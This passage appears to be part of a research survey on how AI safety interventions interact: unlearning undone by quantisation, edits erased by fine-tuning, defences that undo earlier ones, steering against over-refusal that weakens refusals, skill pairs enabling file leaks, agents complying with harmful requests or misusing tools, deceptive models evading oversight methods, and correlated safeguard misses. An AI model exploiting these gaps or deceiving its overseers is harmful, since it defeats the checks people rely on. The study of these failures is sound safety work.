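Newer methods reduce the problem. *KUDA* (2026) reports that its unlearning largely survives quantisation to 8 and 4 bits, although the 4-bit models lose some general ability. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) also reports that forgetting persists at 4 bits, but its figures differ between two collections of text. For news articles, quantisation partly reversed the unlearning, raising the score for knowledge the model should have forgotten from about 19 to 29. For books, the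 score fell from about 31 to 25.

Because the cause is mechanical, developers can check for it before testing any behaviour. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) measures the fraction of changed weights that still differ after rounding. A low fraction is a clear warning, but a high one is less conclusive because rounding may still have erased the changes that matter.

Two compression steps can interact just as abruptly. In *Prune-then-Quantize or Quantize-then-Prune?*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) propose that the less damaging step should come first. They pruned 5% of the weights and quantised the rest, in both orders, and measured perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text. The two orders differed by less than 0.02 from 9 bits down to 5, but at 4 bits quantising first was worse by about 50. Someone who tested only the five higher bit widths could have concluded that order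 is irrelevant, which is the problem with restricted ranges that Lewontin warned about.

### Edits followed by fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a model after editing it, to adapt it to a task. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects the edits in 254 configurations with older models. They found that edits generally decay, by an amount that depends on the configuration. The table gives the share of correct edits after 100 edits on a question-answering dataset. Full fine-tuning updates all the weights, while LoRA trains a small set of added ones.

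| Model and editing method | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99% | 89% | 98% |
| GPT2-XL, MEMIT | 80% | 58% | 81% |
| GPT2-XL, AlphaEdit | 97% | 68% | 18% |
| Llama 2, MEMIT | 86% | 76% | 23% |
| Llama 2, AlphaEdit | 93% | 58% | 22% |

On GPT2-XL, full fine-tuning destroyed most of the AlphaEdit edits but did not reduce the overall success of MEMIT. For MEMIT edits, full fine-tuning did less damage than the other kind of fine-tuning on GPT-J, but much more on Llama 2. A developer who relied on the results from one of these two models would therefore have chosen the more damaging method for the other.

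Cheng and colleagues found that fine-tuning made some failed edits succeed, perhaps by erasing other edits that had interfered with them. Because these new successes can offset lost edits, the overall success rate can understate how many individual facts changed.

### One defence after another

A later safety update can also weaken an earlier one. In *Defenses at Odds*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied pairs of defences in sequence to six models released in 2024. Two defences targeted harmful answers, two targeted leaks of private data, and two targeted stereotypes. In 57 of 144 ordered pairs, the later defence reduced the risk it targeted, but the risk targeted by the earlier one rose. General ability, again measured with MMLU, mostly stayed close to its starting level.

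The study expresses the damage as a relative regression rate. If the first defence lowers a risk by 20 points and the second raises it again by 5, the rate is 25%. On the smaller of two Gemma models, an unlearning method called NPO reversed 70% of the benefit of earlier safety training. On the larger Gemma, the same sequence lowered the safety risk further. The effect also depended on the order of the defences. On a small Llama model, unlearning with RMU reversed 31% of the benefit of earlier safety training, but applying the same safety training after RMU slightly strengthened the unlearning.

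These rates don't measure how far the effects depart from additivity, because the regression is Y(both) − Y(first only), while the contrast also subtracts the later defence's effect on an undefended model. CAT, a safety training method, reversed between 19% and 72% of the gain in all twelve cases where it followed a defence against stereotypes. This could be an interaction, but if CAT raises any model's stereotype score by about the same amount, the effects are additive and testing CAT alone would have revealed the problem. The experiment produced all four results needed to distinguish these cases, because each defence also came first in other sequences.

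Single defences often have side effects. An earlier study, *One Risk Down, Another Up* (Meng, Cong and colleagues, 2025), found a significant change in a risk that the defence did not target in 77% of 166 comparisons on 32 defended models. Most of these changes were increases. The study calls them "cross-risk interactions," but they are effects of one intervention on several outcomes, and such effects could still be additive. It also found that simple direct questions can miss increases in risk that more demanding tests reveal.

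Meng, Chen and colleagues trained each sequence only once, so the count of 57 comes from single runs. Some of the weaker conflicts might disappear with different random seeds, and others might appear. The result is still a good reason for developers to repeat old safety tests after each new defence, including tests for risks that the update was not meant to affect.

### Safeguards that help each other

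In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that two safeguards work better together on some tests. They removed documents about potentially dangerous biology from the training data to keep that knowledge out of the models, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They also applied circuit-breaking to some models to disrupt the use of such knowledge. This method trains a model so that harmful topics no longer produce their usual internal activity.

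Models with both filtering and circuit-breaking were more resistant than models with either safeguard alone in two tests. One test put sample questions and answers in the prompt, and the other altered the model's internal activity directly. A third test supplied a passage that contained the answer. Filtering alone did not help in that test because the model could get the information it had never learned from the passage, but filtered models with circuit-breaking answered poorly.

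On direct questions and most other tests, the combination did about as well as one safeguard alone. When the researchers retrained the models on the removed topic, filtering alone remained effective through 10,000 training steps, and adding circuit-breaking helped only slightly, if at all. Circuit-breaking alone quickly lost its effect, even when the retraining text was unrelated to the topic.

These gains don't require a favourable interaction. If filtering works in one environment and circuit-breaking in another, the combination covers both even when the interaction contrast is zero in each. The combination can also beat either safeguard alone when their effects are less than additive. For example, if an unprotected model answers 50% of questions, one with either safeguard answers 35%, and one with both answers 30%, adding the second safeguard lowers the rate by 5 points, compared with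 15 when it is used alone.

Covering two conditions separately also doesn't guarantee protection when they occur together, because the conditions can interact. None of the models resisted a test that combined retraining with a supplied passage.

The researchers also added training on documents with deliberately false biology, expecting it to suppress the filtered models' knowledge further, but it often raised the models' test scores. They suspect that even false biology made the models better at exploiting clues in the questions.

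### Steering that passes the usual checks

Steering changes a model's behaviour without changing its weights. It usually adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activity while the model writes an answer. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé used steering to reduce over-refusal, where a model rejects harmless requests that only look dangerous. They tested five methods on four models with up to 8 billion parameters.

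The intervention succeeded by the usual standards. Most versions answered more of the harmless requests. The models mostly retained their general knowledge, mathematical ability and fluency, and they mostly continued to refuse plainly harmful requests. The methods included a step designed to preserve those refusals.

The researchers then placed harmful requests in a different context and measured safety again. The safety score fell in all 20 combinations of method and model, by 5 to 30 points on a 100-point scale. The average fall was about 16 points, compared with about 1 point for the same kind of request in its ordinary form.

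On Llama 3.1 8B, the effect of one intervention depended on the environment. It lowered the safety score from 97 to 93 for ordinary requests and from 55 to 27 in the changed context, an interaction of (27 − 55) − (93 − 97) = −24 points. In relative terms, however, the unsafe share grew more for ordinary requests, where it more than doubled from 3% to 7%, than in the changed context, where it rose by about 60%, from 45% to 73%. A small change in percentage points can therefore be an early warning when the starting rate is low, although a 4-point difference was within the noise in this test.

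Goyal and Daumé trace the problem to the model's internal activity, where harmful requests resemble harmless ones more closely in the changed context. A vector that encourages the model to answer harmless requests therefore also encourages it to answer harmful ones. The study covers one kind of steering and fairly small models, but the failure occurred with all five methods.

A tester may also not know which behaviour to check. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) proposes an automated search that compares a model before and after an intervention, suggests possible differences and tests them on further prompts. It applies the search separately to editing, unlearning and a form of training on another model's reasoning. The same approach could compare a model with two interventions to models with only one.

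### Several steering vectors at once

*Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) notes that when a developer adds two steering vectors at the same point in a model, order makes no difference. But the vectors' effects on the answer may not add up, because the model's later layers are nonlinear. If the effects did add up, a developer could keep a library of vectors and switch on whichever ones a customer wanted.

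Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, tested steering vectors for 36 writing traits, such as a formal tone or the use of similes, on two models. Trait expression was 16 to 40 points lower on a 100-point scale with two vectors active than with one. With four active, most ways of combining them produced no net expression of the desired traits.

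Part of this loss occurs because some of the methods average the vectors, which halves the strength of each, and not because the vectors interact. Methods that keep each vector at full strength give a fairer comparison. One applies the vectors in different layers, and trait expression still fell by 27 points on one model and 19 on the other. The answers' coherence score also fell below 50 out of 100. Averaging vectors of equal length kept the text more coherent but often expressed the traits only weakly.

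Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*. They chose a suitable layer and strength for each steering vector and tested combinations of vectors on four models. A vector for the language of the answer combined well with one that affects refusals, and on average the pair controlled both properties better than written instructions did. The language vector combined less reliably with one for conciseness, and on average that pair did worse than written instructions.

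Kang and colleagues suggest that the angle between vectors explains the difference. If two vectors are perpendicular, adding one leaves the activity along the other unchanged at that point in the model. The language and refusal vectors were nearly perpendicular, while the language and conciseness vectors overlapped slightly in later layers. This explanation is plausible but rests on few pairs. When Subbiah and colleagues made vectors that acted in the same layer perpendicular, trait expression still fell by 16 to 29 points, so perpendicular vectors may help but don't guarantee that the effects will add up.

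The comparison with written instructions also doesn't test whether the vectors' effects add up, because two vectors can beat an instruction even if each weakens the other. To predict how an untested pair will perform, a developer needs to know how much of each vector's separate effect remains when the two are combined, and this may change with the task. Subbiah and colleagues found that many vectors, even when used alone, lost much of their effect when the task changed from short questions to summaries and emails.

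### Disabling parts of a model

Researchers also study a model's internal parts by disabling them one at a time, but this works poorly when another part can take over. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They found that certain attention heads, which move information between words, copy the correct name, Mary. Disabling these heads did surprisingly little damage, because backup heads that normally contribute little took over.

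This is called self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found it between whole layers of a larger model and gave it that name. It occurred even though the model was trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts during training and might have taught the model to compensate. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found self-repair in several families of models on ordinary text. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly between prompts, sometimes more than making up for the effect that had been removed.

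Rushing and Nanda show that part of self-repair comes from a step that rescales the model's total internal activity before the output. Removing one head can shrink that total, so the rescaling enlarges everything that remains, which can partly make up for the loss without a dedicated backup.

An invented example shows how this affects ablations. Suppose a model completes 90% of sentences correctly with a main head and its backup, 88% with only the backup, 90% with only the main head, and 30% with neither. Removing only the main head lowers accuracy by 2 points and removing only the backup doesn't change it, but removing both lowers it by 60. The contrast is 90 − 90 − 88 + 30 = −58 points. In the earlier example of long chats, adding up the results of single ablations counted a harmful interaction twice. Here the sum is only 2 points, so it misses nearly all of the 60-point drop. The same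 can happen when a developer deletes one of two overlapping lines from a system prompt.

Disabling attention heads two at a time would reveal when one backs up another, but a model with 1,000 heads has 499,500 pairs, and some functions may have more than one backup. Researchers can narrow the search by looking for parts whose activity changes when another part is disabled. They still need the right prompts, because the amount of self-repair varies from prompt to prompt.

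Recent studies use similar methods to investigate why interventions conflict. In 11 selected cases, Meng, Chen and colleagues restored one aspect of a defended model's internal activity to its value before the defence. If a measure of risk rose, the defence had depended at least partly on changing that activity. In some conflicts, the later defence had pushed the same activity back. Penalising such reversals during training reduced the loss of earlier protection in six selected cases.

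Meng and colleagues (2025) instead intervened on individual neurons. Restoring certain neurons to their original activity partly reversed the unwanted side effects. Preventing direct updates to those neurons during training offset between 35% and 196% of the increase in other risks across five selected cases. Both studies give evidence that a conflict can have an identifiable internal cause. But a negative result would not rule one out, because restoring one part might have no visible effect if other parts compensate, which is known as self-repair.

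The effects of changing whole layers can overlap in a similar way. Cheng and colleagues edited 100 facts in Llama 2 and then fine-tuned some of its layers. Edit success fell from 96% to 66% when they fine-tuned only the edited layers, and to 72% when they fine-tuned only the others. If these losses added up, fine-tuning all layers would leave 42%. Cheng and colleagues report 98% and conclude that partial fine-tuning erases more edits than full fine-tuning. However, that figure and the one for 1,000 edits both match the study's main results for a different model, GPT2-XL, so they may be an error. The main results for Llama 2 range from 48% to 66%, depending on the kind of fine-tuning. All of these figures are above 42%, so the combined loss is less than the sum whichever is correct, but the conclusion about partial fine-tuning depends on the 98% figure.

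### Explanations that depend on the dataset

Even careful ablations show how a model works only on the prompts the researchers used. Researchers often look for a circuit, a small set of parts that carries out a task, using sentences built from a single template. This makes the circuit easier to find, but parts that seem irrelevant for those sentences may matter for others.

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) replaced a model's internal representations with simpler ones that closely reproduced its behaviour on familiar data. The simplified version could behave differently from the original on new kinds of input. An explanation can therefore be accurate on narrow data and still omit something the model uses on other inputs.

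Tools for finding internal features have a similar weakness. Goyal and Daumé cite work on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity down into features that people can interpret. Which features an autoencoder finds depends heavily on its training data, and it often fails to isolate a clear one for refusal. An experimenter who disables only the features it finds may miss the most important one.

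Narrow circuits don't always fail. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-2 small's circuit for completing names on sentences where the original explanation predicted failure. The circuit still worked, reusing the same parts but needing some additional connections. The list of parts carried over better than the account of how they worked together, and a developer would need that account to predict an interaction.

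## Whether parts that are safe alone are safe together

Developers, auditors and app stores often approve the parts of a system one at a time. They then need to know whether a system built only from approved parts is itself safe. A short proof shows that such a system can be unsafe, and two studies from 2026 examined how often this happens. Safeguards raise a similar question, because each one misses some dangerous actions and the developer hopes they don't all miss the same ones.

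### A proof with three capabilities

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) describes a system by its capabilities, such as searching for flights or reading a customer's profile, and by rules for which capabilities unlock others. Some rules have several requirements, as in Spera's travel example, where an agent can issue an itinerary only after booking both a flight and a hotel. Applying the rules until they unlock nothing new gives every capability the system can reach, and the system is safe if none of these is forbidden.

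The proof uses three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, where f is forbidden. The only rule is that u₁ and u₂ together unlock f. An agent with only u₁ or only u₂ can't use the rule, so it is safe. A system that combines the two agents reaches f, just as Bob in the earlier example gained access to the bank account only after two updates.

This can only happen if some rule has more than one requirement. If every rule had just one, anything the combined system reached would trace back to a single starting capability, and the agent with that capability could have reached it alone. Spera's contribution is to apply this mathematics to AI agents; Spera acknowledges that the mathematics isn't new and that security researchers have studied combined permissions for decades.

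The proof shows that a system isn't necessarily safe just because each part is safe alone. Spera's further claim that better component design can't fix the problem is too strong, because a stricter check on components can. In the example, a reviewer who rejects every component with u₁ will never approve an unsafe combination. But this check would also rule out every harmless use of u₁, which would be a very large loss for a capability such as internet access.

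Spera also proves that every subset of a safe set of capabilities is safe, so a check of the full system covers all smaller versions. This holds because capabilities in the model can only enable outcomes, never block them. The result doesn't apply to safeguards, since removing a filter can make a safe system dangerous.

If a developer knows all the rules, checking a particular system is fast. Spera's own algorithm can also quickly decide whether an unsafe combination is minimal, meaning that removing any one member makes it safe, although the paper claims that this is computationally hard. The algorithm checks the whole combination, then checks it again without each member in turn. Listing every minimal unsafe combination can still be slow, because there may be exponentially many. In practice, the larger obstacle is probably that nobody has a complete list of what a language model can do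 with two tools.

The proof doesn't show how often unsafe combinations occur. Spera examined 900 records of tasks that used several tools and found that 42.6% included a step with more than one requirement. Such steps are common, but most are presumably as harmless as the itinerary example.

### How common risky pairs are in a skill registry

*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) searched ClawHub, a public registry of skills, for forbidden combinations. A skill is a package of instructions and code that a user adds to an agent, and many agents make every installed skill available in the same session. The researchers tried to download all 5,128 entries and obtained 1,520.

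A program searched each skill for signs of eight capabilities, such as reading files or sending data over the internet. The researchers defined ten forbidden combinations of these capabilities. One is reading files and sending data, which could let an agent leak private files. On their own, 651 skills contained none of the ten combinations. These skills form 211,575 pairs, and the program flagged a forbidden combination in 47,075 of them, or 22%.

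That figure greatly overstates the risk, because words as well as code could trigger the program, even a manual that mentioned credentials only to say the skill didn't need any. Two language models and then a person reviewed 200 of the matches between a pair and a forbidden combination. After weighting for how common each combination was, about 18% of matches were real risks, with a 95% interval from 11% to 27%. If a pair's matches are either all real or all false, about 4% of the pairs are risky. The estimate depends on one reviewer, who saw the models' verdicts before deciding.

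Even 4% matters when people install many skills. Ten skills chosen at random from the 651 form 45 pairs, of which nearly two would be risky on average. However, the program flagged 57% of all 1,520 skills as risky alone, so someone who picked three of them at random would have a 92% chance of including at least one flagged skill. Checking pairs will therefore mainly help users who already avoid skills that are risky alone, though many of the flags are probably false alarms.

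### Possible combinations and harmful ones

A pair of skills counts as risky in this study if it makes some harm possible, whether or not an agent would do the harm. Wang and colleagues found large differences in whether models complied with a harmful request. Each model received the same explicitly harmful request and the text of two skills that matched a forbidden combination. In nine trials each, Claude Haiku 4.5 issued all the necessary commands every time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 always refused. Claude Opus 4.7 issued only the first command in eight trials and refused in the other. Six models from other companies had no tools and only had to respond in text. The number of trials in which they fully complied ranged from one to all nine.

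The researchers then kept the request the same and changed the skills. The six models complied in 17 of 18 trials with no skills installed, in 12 with only the first skill, in 11 with only the second and in 11 with both. The pair was no more dangerous than either skill alone. The interaction contrast is still +28 percentage points, because each skill alone reduced compliance and adding the other reduced it little or no further. With so few trials, the random error is about 20 points, so the interaction may not be real. But the example shows that a positive contrast for a harmful outcome doesn't by itself mean that a combination is dangerous.

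The experiment also doesn't show that the combination is irrelevant. Models without tools can't do more when someone installs a skill. The Claude models had tools, but these included a command line in every trial, so the models could run commands whichever skills were installed. To measure the effect of the combination, researchers would need to test agents that get their access only from the skills.

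Wang and colleagues propose a check that warns users when a new skill would complete a forbidden combination with skills already installed. The check takes less than a millisecond, so a registry could run it at every installation. It detects only the ten listed combinations, and it inherits the false alarms of the program that labels the skills.

### Failures without a harmful request

Zhang and colleagues searched for harm that arose without an attacker or a request for it. The updates to the agent's memory, prompts, skills and tools came from ordinary self-improvement methods. They used the four-version design described earlier, with an agent based on the model Qwen3-32B, and counted a case only if each update alone was safe and left the agent able to do its task. For groups of three updates, they ran all eight versions and required the seven with fewer than three updates to be safe and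 useful.

| Benchmark | Unsafe with two updates | Unsafe only with all three | Unsafe with two updates and a runtime check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 22 of 157 (14.0%) | 15 of 138 (10.9%) | 2 of 157 (1.3%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 2 of 11 (18.2%) | too few cases | 0 of 11 |
| Agent Security Bench | 19 of 1,243 (1.5%) | 3 of 578 (0.5%) | 1 of 1,243 (0.1%) |

The two highest rates are the least informative. The AgentDojo cases come from 60 variations of one banking request and only ten pairs of updates, all of which include the same tool update. The Agent-SafetyBench rate is 2 out of 11, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 52%. The 1.5% rate on Agent Security Bench comes from a broader set of 47 tasks for ten kinds of agent. In the failures there, the agent used a newly added tool with serious consequences, although the task gave it no reason to. Zhang and colleagues caution that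 they weren't trying to estimate how common such failures are in any deployed system.

Chance could also explain some of the failures, because a language model doesn't always act the same way twice. An agent that misused the new tool in 1.5% of runs, whatever its other updates, would produce about the same failure rate. The researchers reduced this risk by examining each failed run for evidence that the failure depended on both updates. Repeating the single-update runs many times would test this more directly.

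A developer who tested every pair of updates would miss the 18 failures that required three. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. Ten versions each of the memory, prompt and tools give 1,300 combinations of two or three components, and twenty versions of each give 9,200.

The runtime check avoids testing every combination of updates in advance. It records which updates might affect each other, based partly on earlier runs and partly on a language model's predictions. When all the updates in a recorded combination become active in the same decision, the check examines the agent's next action before it takes effect. It examined 20% to 34% of actions and added 20 to 33 seconds per task, while examining every action added 81 to 140 seconds.

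The runtime check also missed fewer failures than retesting the whole agent after each update, which missed 6 of the 22 on AgentDojo and 5 of the 19 on Agent Security Bench. However, the runtime check used the benchmarks' own definitions of a safety violation. In a real product, it would have to detect harmful actions that nobody had defined beforehand.

### The joint miss rate of two safeguards

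A runtime check is usually one of several safeguards. If two safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous actions, and their misses are independent, multiplying the rates shows that 1% of dangerous actions get past both. A short derivation shows what happens when the misses are not independent.

Let X₁ be 1 when the first layer misses a dangerous action and 0 when it catches it, and define X₂ in the same way for the second layer. The averages of X₁ and X₂ are the miss rates, p₁ and p₂. The product X₁X₂ is 1 only when both layers miss, so its average is the joint miss rate. The covariance of two variables is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, which gives

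P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + Cov(X₁, X₂)

The correlation ρ is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. A variable that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Therefore

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two layers each miss 10% of the actions they should catch, their joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.09ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. That rate is 1% if the layers are independent, about 5% if ρ is 0.45, and 10% if they always miss the same actions.

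Independent layers are therefore additive on a log scale, but not in percentage points.

Small correlations matter more when misses are rare. If two layers each miss one action in 1,000 and their misses are independent, both will miss the same action one time in a million. A correlation of 0.1 between their misses raises that rate to about one in 10,000.

The correlation between two layers' misses can also be low when one layer misses everything the other misses. Suppose one layer misses 1% of dangerous actions and the other misses 20%, including all of that 1%. The second layer then adds nothing, but the correlation is only 0.2, the highest possible value for these miss rates. A report on a pair of safeguards should therefore give the joint miss rate as well as the correlation.

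Two layers' misses can be correlated even if the layers share no code or training data, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose one dangerous action in ten is hard to recognise, and each layer misses 70% of the hard ones and one in thirty of the rest, or 10% overall. If the layers miss independently within each group, both miss 49% of the hard actions and about 0.1% of the others, which is 5% of the total. The correlation between their misses is about 0.44, due entirely to the difference in difficulty.

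### Independently written programs

Engineers faced the same problem decades ago with N-version programming. Several teams each write a program from the same specification, all the programs run at once, and the system uses the majority answer. The expected gain in reliability depends on the programs failing independently.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment and then ran on a million more.

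Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the others were all right more than 99% of the time. But two or more failed together in 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Sharing a university didn't explain this, since programs from different universities had faults in common. For example, four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not with the computers' rounding.

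*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses some supporters of N-version programming of misrepresenting the experiment. Knight and Leveson had rejected the assumption that versions fail independently only for this one application, and said that the result might not extend to others. They also wrote that multiple versions could still be useful, although perhaps less reliable than the theory predicted.

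Testing can't easily show that parts that are safe alone are safe together. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify assuming that components fail independently at extremely low failure rates. For example, showing with 95% confidence that the joint miss rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials with no joint misses. Developers often multiply the components' separate miss rates to avoid such a large test.

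### Language models make the same mistakes

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI. Agents using models from several companies wrote the same program in three programming languages, and 48 versions passed the 200 initial tests. In a million further tests, two or more versions failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. The researchers traced many of these failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

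Models also tend to choose the same wrong answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. This measures how often two models agree when both are wrong, whereas the ρ in the formula depends on how often both are wrong. Such agreement matters when one model grades another, because the grader will approve a wrong answer that it would have given itself.

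Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured ρ directly. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding for example whether one followed from the other. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes with the same information:

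9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above about 2.6. Kohli estimated that independent judges would have reached 94% accuracy by majority vote, but the panel reached 72.0%, and the best single judge 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

A panel of judges can outperform its best member even when the judges' errors are correlated. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, a panel of 21 judge configurations was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes but still outperformed every individual judge. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a new family provided more information than adding another prompt for the same one.

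Combining safety checks that use different methods may help more than combining AI judges from different companies. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found that AI judges of agents' actions often missed the same dangerous actions, whereas the misses of an AI judge and a set of fixed rules were much closer to independent.

### Alignment methods with shared weaknesses

Some researchers hope to prevent catastrophic failures of advanced AI through defence in depth, which means using several safety methods so that one can succeed where another fails. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten methods that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together in one case in ten billion if their failures are independent, but in one case in ten if their failures always coincide.

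Dung and Mai compared seven methods against seven conditions that might make a method fail. Three of the methods fit easily into current training: training a model on human ratings, training it on ratings from another AI, and weak-to-strong generalisation, which trains a capable model on labels from a less capable supervisor. These three share almost all their weaknesses. For example, each could fail if a model learned early in training to pretend to be aligned, or if judging an answer were not much easier than producing it.

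Two other methods complement each other better. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, which could expose a deceptive model but could fail if the debaters cooperated to mislead the judge. Representation engineering, which reads and changes a model's internal activity, doesn't rely on two systems opposing each other, but a deceptive model might evade it. Both methods could still fail if a model behaves well in training but generalises dangerously to new situations, which Dung and Mai consider a weakness of six of the seven methods.

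The analysis rests on theoretical judgment, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory. Their summary table is inconsistent with their text in places, such as on whether deception threatens iterated amplification, a method in which a person divides hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems. The analysis also identifies shared weaknesses without measuring how often methods fail together, and two methods that are both vulnerable to deception in principle might rarely fail on the same model. It is therefore more useful for deciding which pairs of methods to test together than for estimating the chance that they will fail together.

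### What correlated layers still add

Correlated layers can still reduce risk considerably. In the example with ρ = 0.45, the second layer halves the number of dangerous actions that get through. When Ron and colleagues combined their programs in groups of three and took a majority vote, the average number of failures per million tests fell from 387 to 131, and 68% of the groups never failed. But independent programs would have averaged only about 0.3 failures, based on the study's expected number of coincidences.

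How the layers combine also matters. A majority vote can let poor judges overrule a good one, but many safeguards block an action if any layer objects. In Kohli's main test, all nine judges were wrong on the same 5% of items, while the best judge alone was wrong on 28%. The comparison is loose because the task had three possible answers, but it suggests that judges that add little to a vote may still catch cases that others miss. Blocking on any objection also causes more false alarms. Two independent layers that each block 5% of harmless actions together block nearly 10%. The total is lower if the layers are correlated, because they often block the same harmless actions.

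When one layer's objection is enough to block an action, adding a layer can't raise the miss rate as long as the other layers and the agent's behaviour stay the same. But a new layer can change the agent's behaviour. In ClawsBench, a safety rule caused an agent to ignore a legitimate warning in a document. People can also undo the benefit by relaxing the other layers. Knight and Leveson describe proposals to accept less reliable individual programs because a vote among them would make up for it, which is a bad idea if the programs fail together.

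Adding layers helps less when some cases are hard for all of them. With the earlier assumptions about hard and easy cases, a single layer misses 10% of dangerous actions and ten layers together would miss 0.28%, or about one in 350. If the layers failed independently, ten would miss only one in ten billion. The benefit also shrinks if hard cases are more common in deployment than in the tests. If they make up half of the dangerous actions instead of a tenth, the same layers perform worse: one misses 37% and two miss 25%, so the second stops only a third of what gets past the first.

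## How the choice of test environments biases the conclusion

The same two safeguards look worse when hard cases make up more of the test. The choice of test environments can therefore shift a result even when every measurement is accurate. Some of these shifts have a predictable direction, and a developer who knows that direction can judge whether a reassuring result is likely to overstate safety.

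### Answer format and scoring

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models from February 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, on about 2,600 items in four configurations. One configuration gave the item directly to the model, and the other three used scaffolds. In ReAct, the model reasons and can use simple tools in a loop. In the critic scaffold, a second copy of the model reviews the first one's answer. Map-reduce splits the question into sub-questions, answers each in a separate model call, and combines the results. The benchmarks covered social bias (BBQ), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), refusals, and sycophancy, defined as agreeing with the user's stated opinion. After exclusions, 60,112 scored responses remained.

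In a separate experiment, Gringras gave five models the same 220 questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. The table gives the share of safe or correct answers.

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 pp |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 pp |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 pp |
| Facts about AI (control) | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 pp |
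| MMLU (control) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 pp |

Multiple-choice questions made the models look less safe and more knowledgeable than open-ended questions did. The format also changed their ranking. GPT-5.2 resisted sycophancy best in multiple-choice form, with 57.1% against 42.1% for Opus, but Opus was best in open-ended form, with 75.0% against 60.0% for GPT-5.2. Switching from multiple-choice to open-ended questions therefore raised Opus's score by 30 points more than GPT-5.2's.

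Some of these gaps may come from the scoring, because a program scored the multiple-choice answers while another AI model judged the open-ended ones. In an earlier post, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, Gringras argued that a lenient judge would have raised the scores on the two controls as well. That argument is weak because the control on facts about AI had only ten questions, so its 95% interval runs from −16 to +15 points, and because the judge used different instructions for each benchmark. The October 2026 version of the study attributes the gaps to the whole test procedure instead, and revises the BBQ gap from the post's 16.2 points to 4.8.

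Format may also explain much of the damage that one scaffold, map-reduce, seemed to do. It lowered the average safety score by 7.3 points, from 75.9% to 68.6%. (The loss is still 5.6 points without the results from Opus, the model Gringras mainly used to build the test software.) The step that splits the question usually dropped the answer options, which appeared in half of the questions going in but only 8 of the 423 sub-questions coming out.

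Gringras then gave every worker the options and tested five models on 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA. Of the 1,000 answers in each condition, 854 were safe with direct prompting, 681 with ordinary map-reduce and 784 with the options restored. Restoring the options recovered about 60% of the loss overall, ranging from 91% for Opus to none for Llama 4. Gringras also told the workers to consider the options, which may account for part of the recovery.

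A multiple-choice test probably overstates the harm from map-reduce for a product whose users ask open questions, since open questions have no answer options to lose. Gringras did not test this directly. The format experiment used a different scaffold, which gave every worker the full question and hardly changed the overall score in either format.

Scoring errors can create an apparent interaction where none exists. An error cancels in the interaction contrast if it is the same for all four versions of a system, but not if it depends on which components are present. While comparing commercial agent frameworks, Gringras found that the scoring program sometimes read the pronoun "I" as answer option I. One framework's answers averaged 765 characters and another's were single letters, so the bug mostly affected the first. Correcting it reduced the gap between them from 48 points to 15.

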